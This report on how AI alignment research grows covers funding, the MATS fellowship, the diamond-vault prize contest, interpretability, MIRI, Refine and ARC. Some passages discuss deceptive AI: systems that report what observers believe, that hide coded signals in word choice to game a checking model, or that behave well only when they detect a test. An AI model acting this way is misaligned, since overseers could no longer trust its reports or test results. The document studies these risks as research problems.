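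Good projects may also be scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held up its funding. But he added that his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent ones ready to start. Hiring more grantmakers would not necessarily increase the number of such projects.

Some funders now try to create projects themselves. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which the funder writes a plan for a new organisation and looks for someone to run it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a 2026 appeal for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This approach makes the funder's own view of the problem more important. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for instance, describes a search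 for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. A billion dollars from funders with that aim would enlarge the bottom rows of the table above, while the same sum spent on testing current models would add little to them.

### What employers ask for

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has twice interviewed people in the field about whom they want to hire. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), its staff held 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types:

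- *Connectors* think conceptually and link theory to experiment. Christiano is one of the examples.
- *Iterators* are strong experimenters who work in quick cycles of trial and result.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

Nearly everyone wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had a backlog of experiments for them to run. Organisations with 10–30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more, because they had outgrown their founders' ability to manage them. Few wanted Connectors, though most would make an exception for someone with a strong record of important ideas. Many interviewees wanted something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, which makes Connectors about 2–3% of the total.

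The interviews measure the demand for breadth within existing programmes, so they don't show that the field has enough people with new ideas. Most small organisations began when one Connector wanted a team to pursue a particular vision, and such a team has little use for a second. A reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews also fit Soares's observation that research leads don't combine.

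Funders who support independent researchers told MATS that they would rather see more proposals on a few established directions than many speculative new ones.

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. This time the main complaint was a shortage of senior people to supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money still turn promising people away and hire those who need little help. They rely heavily on whether someone they trust has worked with the candidate. Some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get internal approval to hire.

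Money can't quickly fix a shortage of supervisors. In an invented example, a field has 100 supervisors with five juniors each, and after two years one junior in ten can supervise. The number of supervisors then rises from 100 to 150, or about 22% a year, however much money is available. To grow faster, the field would have to give each supervisor more juniors, train juniors better or faster, or bring in senior people from elsewhere. The last may be possible, since *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews in 2026, reports that experienced professionals from other fields are already arriving. Eighteen of the interviews were with such people, but most of them had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so the interviews can't show how many are arriving or whether they can lead research.

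Employers asked MATS for standard assessments from mentors and for four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. These changes would help employers choose between applicants but would not produce more supervisors.

Most of the technical organisations interviewed also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Senior engineers already get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who tend to accept bad code. If the organisations are right, a programme that trains Iterators to meet today's demand may be preparing them for jobs that are about to become scarcer. But nobody had checked how well the 2024 predictions held up, and the interviewees in 2024 disagreed about future needs. MATS also has an interest in the answers, since it trains researchers and was asking for donations in the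 same report.

### What researchers think of their own field

AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 18% helped lead an alignment organisation, and roughly 60% had been in the field for less than two years.

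AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports how far respondents agreed with various statements on a five-point scale. They generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reaches human-level general ability, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. Yet they were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which were already popular, and least enthusiastic about theory.

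Much like Wentworth, AE Studio thinks researchers prefer these topics because they offer visible progress and prestige. It concludes that neglected approaches, which it works on itself, deserve more support. The answers also fit a simpler explanation, that people believe in the popular methods but think too few researchers are working on them. Someone who wants ten times as many interpretability researchers and someone who wants a new theory would both deny that the field is on track. Nobody knows how far away a solution is, so even a unanimous answer would be evidence of the field's mood rather than its progress.

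*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 105 areas of technical research. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part. They chose the areas they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed with two statements about each. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

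O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's promise out of 25. Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Most of the other leading areas involved testing or monitoring AI systems. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or better on both questions, so nearly everyone thought money could buy something useful, although they were mostly judging areas close to their own work.

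The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If a fourth person had given it 3, its score would have dropped to about 19.1, tying it for fourth place. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be ranked.

One of the 105 areas was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond vault. On average, the eight people who rated it agreed that it matters (4.25 for importance) but were close to neutral on whether $10 million would help (3.25 for tractability). Several areas of computer security had the same pattern. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a more recent ranking for AI security alone, also found that many of the most important areas are among the hardest to carry out.

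O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger, longer programmes. That may be true of security, where much of the work is large-scale engineering. For the vault problem, a middling score could equally mean that $10 million is too little, that two years is too short, that progress would be hard to measure, or that lack of money isn't the obstacle. Each explanation calls for a different response from a funder. Asking the same eight people what $100 million would achieve in two years, and what $10 million would achieve spread over ten, would help distinguish these explanations.

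## Case reports: programmes that add people and projects

Head counts show that the field has grown, but not what a particular sum of money achieved. Four efforts to add people or projects are documented well enough to examine this: a training fellowship, a prize for ideas, a government research fund and the spread of interpretability. None had a control group, so any estimate of what would have happened without them is partly a guess.

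### The MATS fellowship

MATS, the training programme that interviewed employers about hiring, pays newcomers to do research full time for 10–12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Each fellow joins a "stream" led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and messages between meetings. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles. At the end, fellows with a strong project and their mentor's backing can apply to stay for another 6–12 months, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted.

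How much fellows decide for themselves depends on the stream. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists that year's streams. In one on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors choose the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In a much bigger "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before choosing. A stream on agent foundations is for people with both philosophical and mathematical skill, and fellows there may take two weeks to settle on a topic. Benchmark projects are easier for a mentor to assign, because much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right question.

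The programme has grown quickly, according to its own figures for four cohorts. These come from that list, MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025*, and an account of how MATS chose its mentors for winter 2024–25.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

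MATS does not appear to be short of mentors. Their number has grown faster than the number of fellows, although some mentors now share projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS planned to take 80. Twelve advisers from across the field rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research areas. It accepted every mentor who applied in 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

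So willing mentors are plentiful. The limits on growth are how many of them the advisers rate highly and how many fellows MATS can pay, house and manage. Employers may still lack supervisors, as they complain, because managing an employee takes far more time than mentoring a fellow. At the minimum of one hour a week each, 120 fellows need 1,440 hours of mentoring over 12 weeks, which is less than one person's working year. Many mentors give more than that, but even three times as much would be modest for a hundred people.

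Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) that applications from mentors grow 2.2-fold each year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers the programme places grows only 1.25-fold. Kidd would like the field to become 10–100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold, and even a tenfold increase would need 33% a year. He concludes that the field mainly lacks training programmes and people to found organisations, though he admits a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

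When raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, or $4.9 million for a cohort of 120. The cost per fellow has probably risen since, because MATS now offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing and free housing. A six-month extension can cost another $94,000 if the fellow spends the whole computing budget. These figures exclude any research the mentors would otherwise have done.

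#### Who gets in, and whether the standard has fallen

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly 120 received offers. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of several years of applications, compares what MATS knew about applicants with how mentors later rated them. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no connection with the later ratings, partly because most people admitted had done well on the test and so their scores didn't differ much. But everything in the applications together explained only 8–34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

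This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to expand the programme. If MATS can't reliably tell which of its stronger applicants will do best, it shouldn't lose much by accepting some of those it now narrowly rejects.

Others think that expansion has already lowered the standard. In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that the bar had risen with every cohort, citing mentors' ratings among his evidence. A critic said it was "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had got worse, and claimed that half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed that. The later analysis supports neither view, since average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten across four cohorts. However, the mentors also changed between cohorts, and a mentor who wants good experiments will rate highly someone the critic would consider a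 poor recruit.

Someone who was a fellow in two cohorts, four apart, thought that quality had slipped slightly, though they said the earlier group had more very incompetent people as well as more very impressive ones. Another commenter suggested that quality might decline because the first cohorts could draw on a limited supply of people who had been interested in AI safety for years. If so, any new programme's early results will look better than those it can sustain.

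The more serious criticism is about what fellows work on. One commenter accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors and that the decision had been difficult. The commenter then apologised for singling out MATS, called it the best-run organisation they had seen, and said their real disagreement was with most of the field. Another researcher thought most projects at a recent poster session were shallow, but accepted that three months is very short for deep work. They also pointed out that fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. This is the same drift towards easy problems that Wentworth describes, but it happens over three months rather than several years.

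#### What fellows went on to do

MATS says that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In mid-2026, it reported 527 alumni, about 10% of whom had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It also counts more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. That is about 0.4 publications per alumnus, though many papers have several fellows as authors and recent fellows have had little time to publish.

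It is much harder to say how much of this MATS caused. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" could mean a wide range of probabilities. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.

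*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a later survey that asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Better research or technical skills came top with 32 mentions, while a stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Someone with better skills can do research that nobody would have done otherwise, but a stronger CV may only help them get a job that another good applicant would have taken, especially at organisations that already turn promising people away. The survey was voluntary, and the analysis warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer it.

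Many fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. MATS doesn't formally require experience, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, says that in practice applicants need some finished research. Suppose half of a cohort of 120 would have found safety work without MATS, and 75% find it with MATS. The programme then adds 30 people, at $163,000 each. If only a quarter would have found safety work without MATS, the programme adds 60 people, at half the price per person. Nobody knows the true share, and it affects the programme's value far more than the size of the stipend does.

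Recruitment can also backfire. In a comment on Kidd's post, a person who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruiting workshops in 2018–2020 described their most obvious success. They had persuaded someone to take AI safety seriously, and a few months later that person left their job to work on making OpenAI's models more capable.

### A prize for new ideas

A programme like MATS can place people in existing projects, but the field may be short of new ideas. Kidd's answer is to fund more contests and bounties, since most clever people don't work on alignment. The best-documented contest of this type was in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the diamond vault problem.

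Entrants had to find a training method that would produce the "direct translator", which reports what has happened to the diamond, rather than the "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so the footage looks the same, only the direct translator's answer changes.

The organisers tested each proposal by trying to describe a situation in which it would still produce the human simulator. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as it got past all the counterexamples the organisers had listed up to then. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent in 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. By the end there were 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000 and 24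 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, which is about what MATS would spend on seven more fellows.

#### How one idea developed

The most popular idea shows what entrants contributed. Since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, you might reward a system whose answers vary more, but it could earn that reward by answering at random. The next step is to give the answers to a second AI that has to predict something from them, and reward the answers that help it. True answers would help the second AI, unlike random ones.

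This fails too, because the first system could hide a code in its choice of words. For example, "the diamond is there" and "there is the diamond" mean the same thing to a person but could signal different things to the second AI. Several entrants therefore restricted the answers to a few options or required them to be consistent with each other. The organisers replied that the system could still hide its code in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Avoiding questions about the moon doesn't help much, because nobody can check whether someone has tampered with the camera either.

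Proposals that reached this last stage won prizes. Each step responded to the failure of the one before, so the work was serial, but it moved quickly because finding a counterexample takes hours or days rather than years. But the test can only reject proposals. If nobody finds a counterexample, the method may be sound, or the judges may not have thought hard enough.

#### Many people, few ideas

The organisers were pleased by the number and quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples new to them. But they had already considered most of the approaches, and they wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". The list of winners also shows this convergence, with 18 of the 33 names under just one of its six ideas, the one about helping a second AI.

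Sam Marks is the only winner listed for a quite different idea, which was to penalise answers that change abruptly when the situation changes only slightly. For example, a thief might put a screen showing fake footage in front of the camera, a little faster at each attempt. At the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so a person watching no longer notices it. The direct translator's answers barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The organisers' counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely alters the system but greatly changes the meaning.

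This supports the worry that extra people mostly repeat each other, at least when they all read the same report and have a few weeks to respond. The rules probably increased the repetition, because the organisers planned to publish summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples only after the deadline, so entrants couldn't learn from each other's failures. If they had published summaries after the first round, fewer people might have submitted the same idea in the second.

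No one solved the problem. The organisers had already thought of most of the approaches, so they would probably have made about as much progress without the contest. Its more lasting benefit may have been finding people who could do this kind of work. Jacob Hilton, who won twice in the first round, later joined the Alignment Research Center, although he was already an AI researcher and might have done so anyway.

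### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's research fund, tries to give specialists from other fields questions they already know how to work on, whereas entrants to the contest all got the same question. Researchers in disciplines from computer science to cognitive science could apply, and the fund's research agenda groups open problems by subject, including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory.

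Researchers from several fields can work on debate between AI systems without first learning the whole of alignment. A complexity theorist can ask which questions a judge with limited time could settle correctly if both sides argued as well as possible. A game theorist can ask whether training would lead the systems to argue that way, and a cognitive scientist can study the mistakes human judges make.

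The parts still have to fit together. The researchers who ran the fund note that debate is useless if training can't in practice reach a safe outcome that exists in theory. A theorem about perfect debaters therefore has little value until someone answers the game theorist's question. Some of these researchers have since left to found Resolution (at first called Sequent).

The fund began with just over £15 million in July 2025, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. After more partners joined, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave a total of over £27 million,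 including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund's former managers now put the total at £30 million.

The money went to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant is therefore around £450,000, enough to employ a small team for a year or two. Projects can also get computing power, and regular advice from one of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment researchers.

These grants are too recent to judge by their results. But the number of projects shows that a funder can find, within a year, several dozen alignment proposals it considers worth supporting. That is many more than the shortage of ready projects at Open Philanthropy would suggest. A government institute with partners in several countries may reach people who would never apply to a charity linked with AI safety.

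The fund divides alignment along the lines of existing disciplines, so researchers only have to change topic slightly and should be cheaper to attract. But a complexity theorist can then go back to their old topic just as easily, as many of the medical researchers in Myers's study did when their grants ran out. The number of grant holders still working on alignment two years after their grants end will be a better measure of growth than the number of papers they publish.

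It is also unclear how much of this research would have happened without the funding. Machine-learning researchers who already studied language models could probably have found money elsewhere, whereas a game theorist with no connection to the field might never have thought of the problem. The approach relies on the few people who understand alignment well enough to put its problems into another discipline's terms. Several of them have now left the institute, which says it is unlikely to run a similar round in 2026.

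### Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, grew because newcomers could download what they needed and start. No single programme built the field. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and changing a model's internal activity. Others published courses, small trained models and lists of open problems.

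A project by fellows and mentors from the first large MATS cohort shows why this suits beginners. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine operations such as rotations. Giving a square a quarter turn and then a half turn, for instance, is the same as giving it a three-quarter turn. They examined the networks' internal workings to see whether different networks learn to do this in the same way, and concluded that all of them used versions of one mathematical method, though the details varied. The work didn't need a large model, and the correct answers were known in advance.

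MATS lists 144 citations for the paper. Later teams studied the same kind of network, disputed the paper's explanation and proposed a fuller one. Research is supposed to build on earlier results in this way, and it could here because anyone could train the same networks and check the explanation.

Interpretability soon became the most popular topic among newcomers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that it featured in 52% of fellows' presentations. A year later, 28% of mentor applicants worked on it, more than on any other topic, though they were less likely than other applicants to be accepted. Nanda alone has supervised about 60 fellows.

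#### The setback of 2025

Much of this work used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many simpler "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hoped each feature would match a recognisable idea, perhaps including deception. Training these networks takes a lot of computing power, so Google DeepMind published hundreds for its open Gemma 2 models in 2024, and many outsiders built on them.

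In March 2025 DeepMind's team reported how well sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a practical task. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The linear probe did better, especially on types of prompt that the detectors had not seen in training. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a much lower priority.

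Supporters of the method replied that the comparison was unfair, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of something researchers already know to look for. Autoencoders might instead find concepts inside a model that nobody had thought to look for, which would matter a great deal if the model's dangerous behaviour came as a surprise. DeepMind's team agreed that autoencoders could still be useful for exploring models. The method had failed on one important kind of task, but the result didn't show that the whole approach was mistaken.

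Nanda's own research also changed direction. He now calls his approach "pragmatic" in MATS's list of streams. He starts from what people will need by the time AI reaches human-level general ability, chooses the parts that can be studied in today's models, and uses whatever tool works, even just reading the model's written reasoning. His colleague Arthur Conmy runs a stream that tests interpretability methods against simpler ones.

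In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd argued that there is still plenty of room to pursue fuller understanding through projects that would take humans decades, because AI systems might do that work much faster.

Sceptics about growth can point out that hundreds of people had improved and extended sparse autoencoders before DeepMind made this comparison. Scores that researchers were aiming to improve, such as how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activity, rose steadily, but this didn't make the method more useful for detecting harmful intent. On the other hand, a team that had invested heavily in the method tested it, published the disappointing result and changed its plans, which is not what you would expect from Wentworth's account of how a field drifts.

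Interpretability would almost certainly have grown without alignment funders, because people also want to understand language models for scientific and commercial reasons. The free tools and courses probably sped up that growth and brought in people without access to a large lab.

### What made the work divisible

In all four cases, newcomers could work in parallel because somebody more experienced had already framed the problem. MATS mentors did this for a handful of fellows at a time, and the vault report did it for everyone who entered the contest. The Alignment Project needed people who could translate between alignment and other disciplines, while in interpretability, software and small models provided much of the framing. A good problem statement or library takes a few people a lot of time to write, but any number of others can then use it, whereas an hour of mentoring helps only the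 fellows who are present.

How easily the work could be checked mattered just as much. An interpretability student can find out within days whether an explanation predicts what a small network will do, and the contest's judges could usually find a flaw in a proposal fairly quickly. But a fellow working on agent foundations may finish the programme without knowing whether the idea was any good, and some theoretical projects in the Alignment Project could end the same way.

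Researchers built on each other's results most in interpretability, where they reused the same code and models. They did so least in the contest, where entrants couldn't see one another's work. In MATS it depends on the stream, since fellows who join an existing agenda can continue what earlier fellows started. In the Alignment Project it will depend on whether anyone has time to combine 60 separate sets of results.

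None of this shows how much faster alignment research became as a whole. Most of the figures come from the organisations that ran the programmes, and programmes that failed early leave fewer records. The cases also differ too much to compare their value for money fairly. A prize pays for a few weeks' work from people who already have an income, while a fellowship supports someone for months and may change their career.

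Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, and many of them must have been nearly as strong as the last people to get an offer. MATS could follow both groups for three years and compare how many work on alignment, and on which problems. The Alignment Project could do the same with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The next contest could show half its entrants every failed proposal so far and the other half none, then count the new ideas each group produces.

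## Case reports: groups built to produce deeper ideas

Four other efforts set out to produce new ways of framing the alignment problem as well as more researchers. They range from an incubator with five participants to a new organisation with a $160 million grant.

### MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, has been trying to produce deeper ideas for the longest time. Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how a system that has beliefs and makes decisions should reason.

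According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the central difficulty is that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of its own environment. In standard theories, the agent is like a chess player, who sits outside the board and knows all the rules. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about. That world is too complicated for it to model in full, and its actions may change its own hardware or program.

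MIRI's researchers have worked out the mathematics for parts of this problem. Logical induction, from 2016, assigns probabilities to facts that a system could calculate but hasn't yet. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the trillionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues treated such probabilities as market prices and found a way to set them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits at limited risk.

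Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is designed for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses a system is considering. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning shifts belief among a set of hypotheses, and its guarantees usually assume that one of them is true. Kosoy and Appel allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and their agent plans for the worst case in the rest.

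*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, started a good deal of new research outside MIRI. It warned that training can produce a system with its own goals, which may differ from what the training rewarded. Evolution, for example, favoured people who left many descendants, but people want other things and invented birth control. If depth means changing what others work on, the paper was one of MIRI's clearest successes.

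#### Growth and failure

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, which involved more engineering and was mostly kept secret. Soares later said the aim was to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind today's neural networks. Much of the work was programming, and MIRI recruited software engineers as well as mathematicians. By December 2019 it had hired nine researchers in two years, which would soon bring the team to 20. MIRI (2019) planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021 and was "optimistic about our ability to convert further research staff hours into faster progress". Soares said he felt less confused each week, though he had expected exciting results sooner.

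A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too difficult or whether the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, its highest annual spending from 2019 to 2023.

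This is discouraging for anyone who wants to hire more people to look for deep ideas. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right, and other groups couldn't correct the work or build on it.

Soares estimated in 2022 that still only three to six people were doing the purely mathematical work, and that at the past decade's pace they would need a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He thought that with fifty people, one of them might find an idea that leads to a solution of the whole problem. Under the economists' formula, ten times as many researchers would cut a century to ten years if nobody duplicated anyone else's work, or to about 32 years if λ were 0.5. No one has tried such an expansion, and MIRI made no effort to enlarge its agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022.

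In January 2024, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and prioritized policy and public communication. In June, it announced that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team, whose members would continue independently. By December, it was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly", both at MIRI and elsewhere. Judging by its figures, MIRI spent $29–36 million between 2019 and 2023, though less of this went to alignment research in the later years.

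MIRI's judgement depends as much on how much time is left as on the research. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AI with human-level general ability was nine years away. If that is right, a programme that needs a century will fail no matter how good its ideas are.

One commenter on the January announcement thought MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and said many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest existed. If alignment researchers share a mistake like that, we can learn little from their failures about what people with different assumptions could do.

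### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, had already tried to find such people. Adam Shimi ran its incubator, Refine, from August to October 2022, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Of the programmes described here, Refine tried most directly to create research leads. Shimi wanted to produce researchers who, like Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth, had radically different agendas of their own.

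Shimi's plan appears in the forum thread *Does Conjecture/Refine work with anyone remotely or is it all in person?*. Five participants would spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they would come up with ideas, write about them and get feedback. Shimi was the only mentor. He thought a generalist mentor would be less likely than a specialist to pull participants towards an existing agenda, and that using one would save the time of the few established conceptual researchers. Five of those researchers, including Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to judge some of the work at the end.

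None of the five participants was British or American. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

#### None out of five

A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi reported the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not ones radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. He scored this as zero out of five. The participants had published about 25 posts, and all said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

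Five people are too few to tell us much, though the result makes a very high success rate unlikely. If Refine had a one-in-ten chance of turning each participant into a research lead, it would still have produced none 59% of the time. One in ten would be an excellent rate for a three-month programme, since employers told MATS they wanted only one or two such people for every fifty experimenters.

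A few weeks is also very early to judge a research agenda. In 2023 one participant, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal, an organisation for agent foundations research. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, helped launch Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. They might have done this without Refine, but a count in 2024 would have been more favourable than Shimi's.

Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups that alignment researchers already use, so he had no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could cope with the insecurity of independent research, had ideas of their own and could admit mistakes. He wished he had begun with a survey of existing research and exercises in finding its weaknesses.

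This last change might work against the programme's purpose. Newcomers who first learn how others see the problem may waste less time on ideas that have already failed, but they may also start to think like everyone else. Having a single mentor carries a similar risk, even if he is a generalist.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new approaches leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He had his own plan for working on that question, so he didn't run a second cohort. He also thought MATS and other programmes now met much of the need, although he didn't expect MATS to reach people from very different backgrounds.

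AFFINE, a 2026 seminar that took up part of this idea, brought thirty people together for a month to think about the foundations of alignment. Its organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to say plainly that the aim was ambitious theory and that nobody expected much progress in a month. Because good mentors are scarce, participants used an app to offer to teach each other. When asked whether they would recommend the seminar, they gave it 9.1 out of ten on average. This shows that they enjoyed the month, but the organisers admit they can't measure whether it freed anyone's thinking.

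### The Alignment Research Center

A small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on one agenda. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually abstract, even among AI safety groups. Since posing the diamond vault problem and running its 2022 prize contest, ARC has focused on explaining mathematically why neural networks behave as they do.

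Mathematicians can often predict the result of a calculation without doing it. For example, they can tell that about one in 21 whole numbers near a billion is prime without testing any. Nobody can do the same for a language model. As Christiano points out in *Returning to ARC*, to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, you have to give it problems and count.

Counting failures is a poor way to estimate how often rare ones happen. If a system does something disastrous in one case out of a million, a tester needs about 100 million cases to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. Counting is even less reliable if the system behaves well whenever it classifies a case as a test. ARC wants to explain why a model gives good answers in training and use the explanation to predict when it will stop giving them. In the vault example, such an explanation might show that the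 system reports the truth only when it predicts that somebody could detect a false report.

#### From a question to a scoreable problem

ARC's work has progressed in several steps, each building on earlier ones. In 2022 Christiano and others asked whether there are general rules for estimating a calculation's result by deduction. They introduced cumulant propagation, which tracks quantities such as the average and the spread through each step of a calculation. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues conjectured that deduction can always do at least as well as any other method of estimation.

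In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* supported this for one kind of network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network made of successive layers, and a wide one has many units in each layer. The paper gives a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it on any sample inputs. Both theory and experiment show that this method takes substantially less computation than sampling.

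However, these networks were untrained, with random settings. For alignment, researchers need to explain trained networks, whose interesting behaviour comes from what they have learned. Christiano is fairly confident that such explanations exist. He is less sure that people can find them, which requires that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training. He puts the chance of this below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

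He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6–12 months. That makes it a better bet for a funder than MIRI's secret programme, which ran for three years before its leaders gave up. But the people pursuing ARC's approach will also decide whether it has failed, and theorists can usually find a reason to continue.

ARC also runs a public contest with the company AIcrowd, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which anyone can try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. In the 2022 contest, the organisers had to search for a flaw in every proposal, but a computer can score entries to the new one because enough sampling will show the right answer. A few people's conceptual work has therefore produced a problem that hundreds of people or AI agents can work on at once.

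ARC made this progress without steady growth. It paused hiring in January 2024, and later that year Christiano left to lead AI safety work at a US government institute. Yet someone who first worked at ARC in 2022 wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen there. This is an insider's impression, but the 2025 conjecture and the 2026 result are consistent with it.

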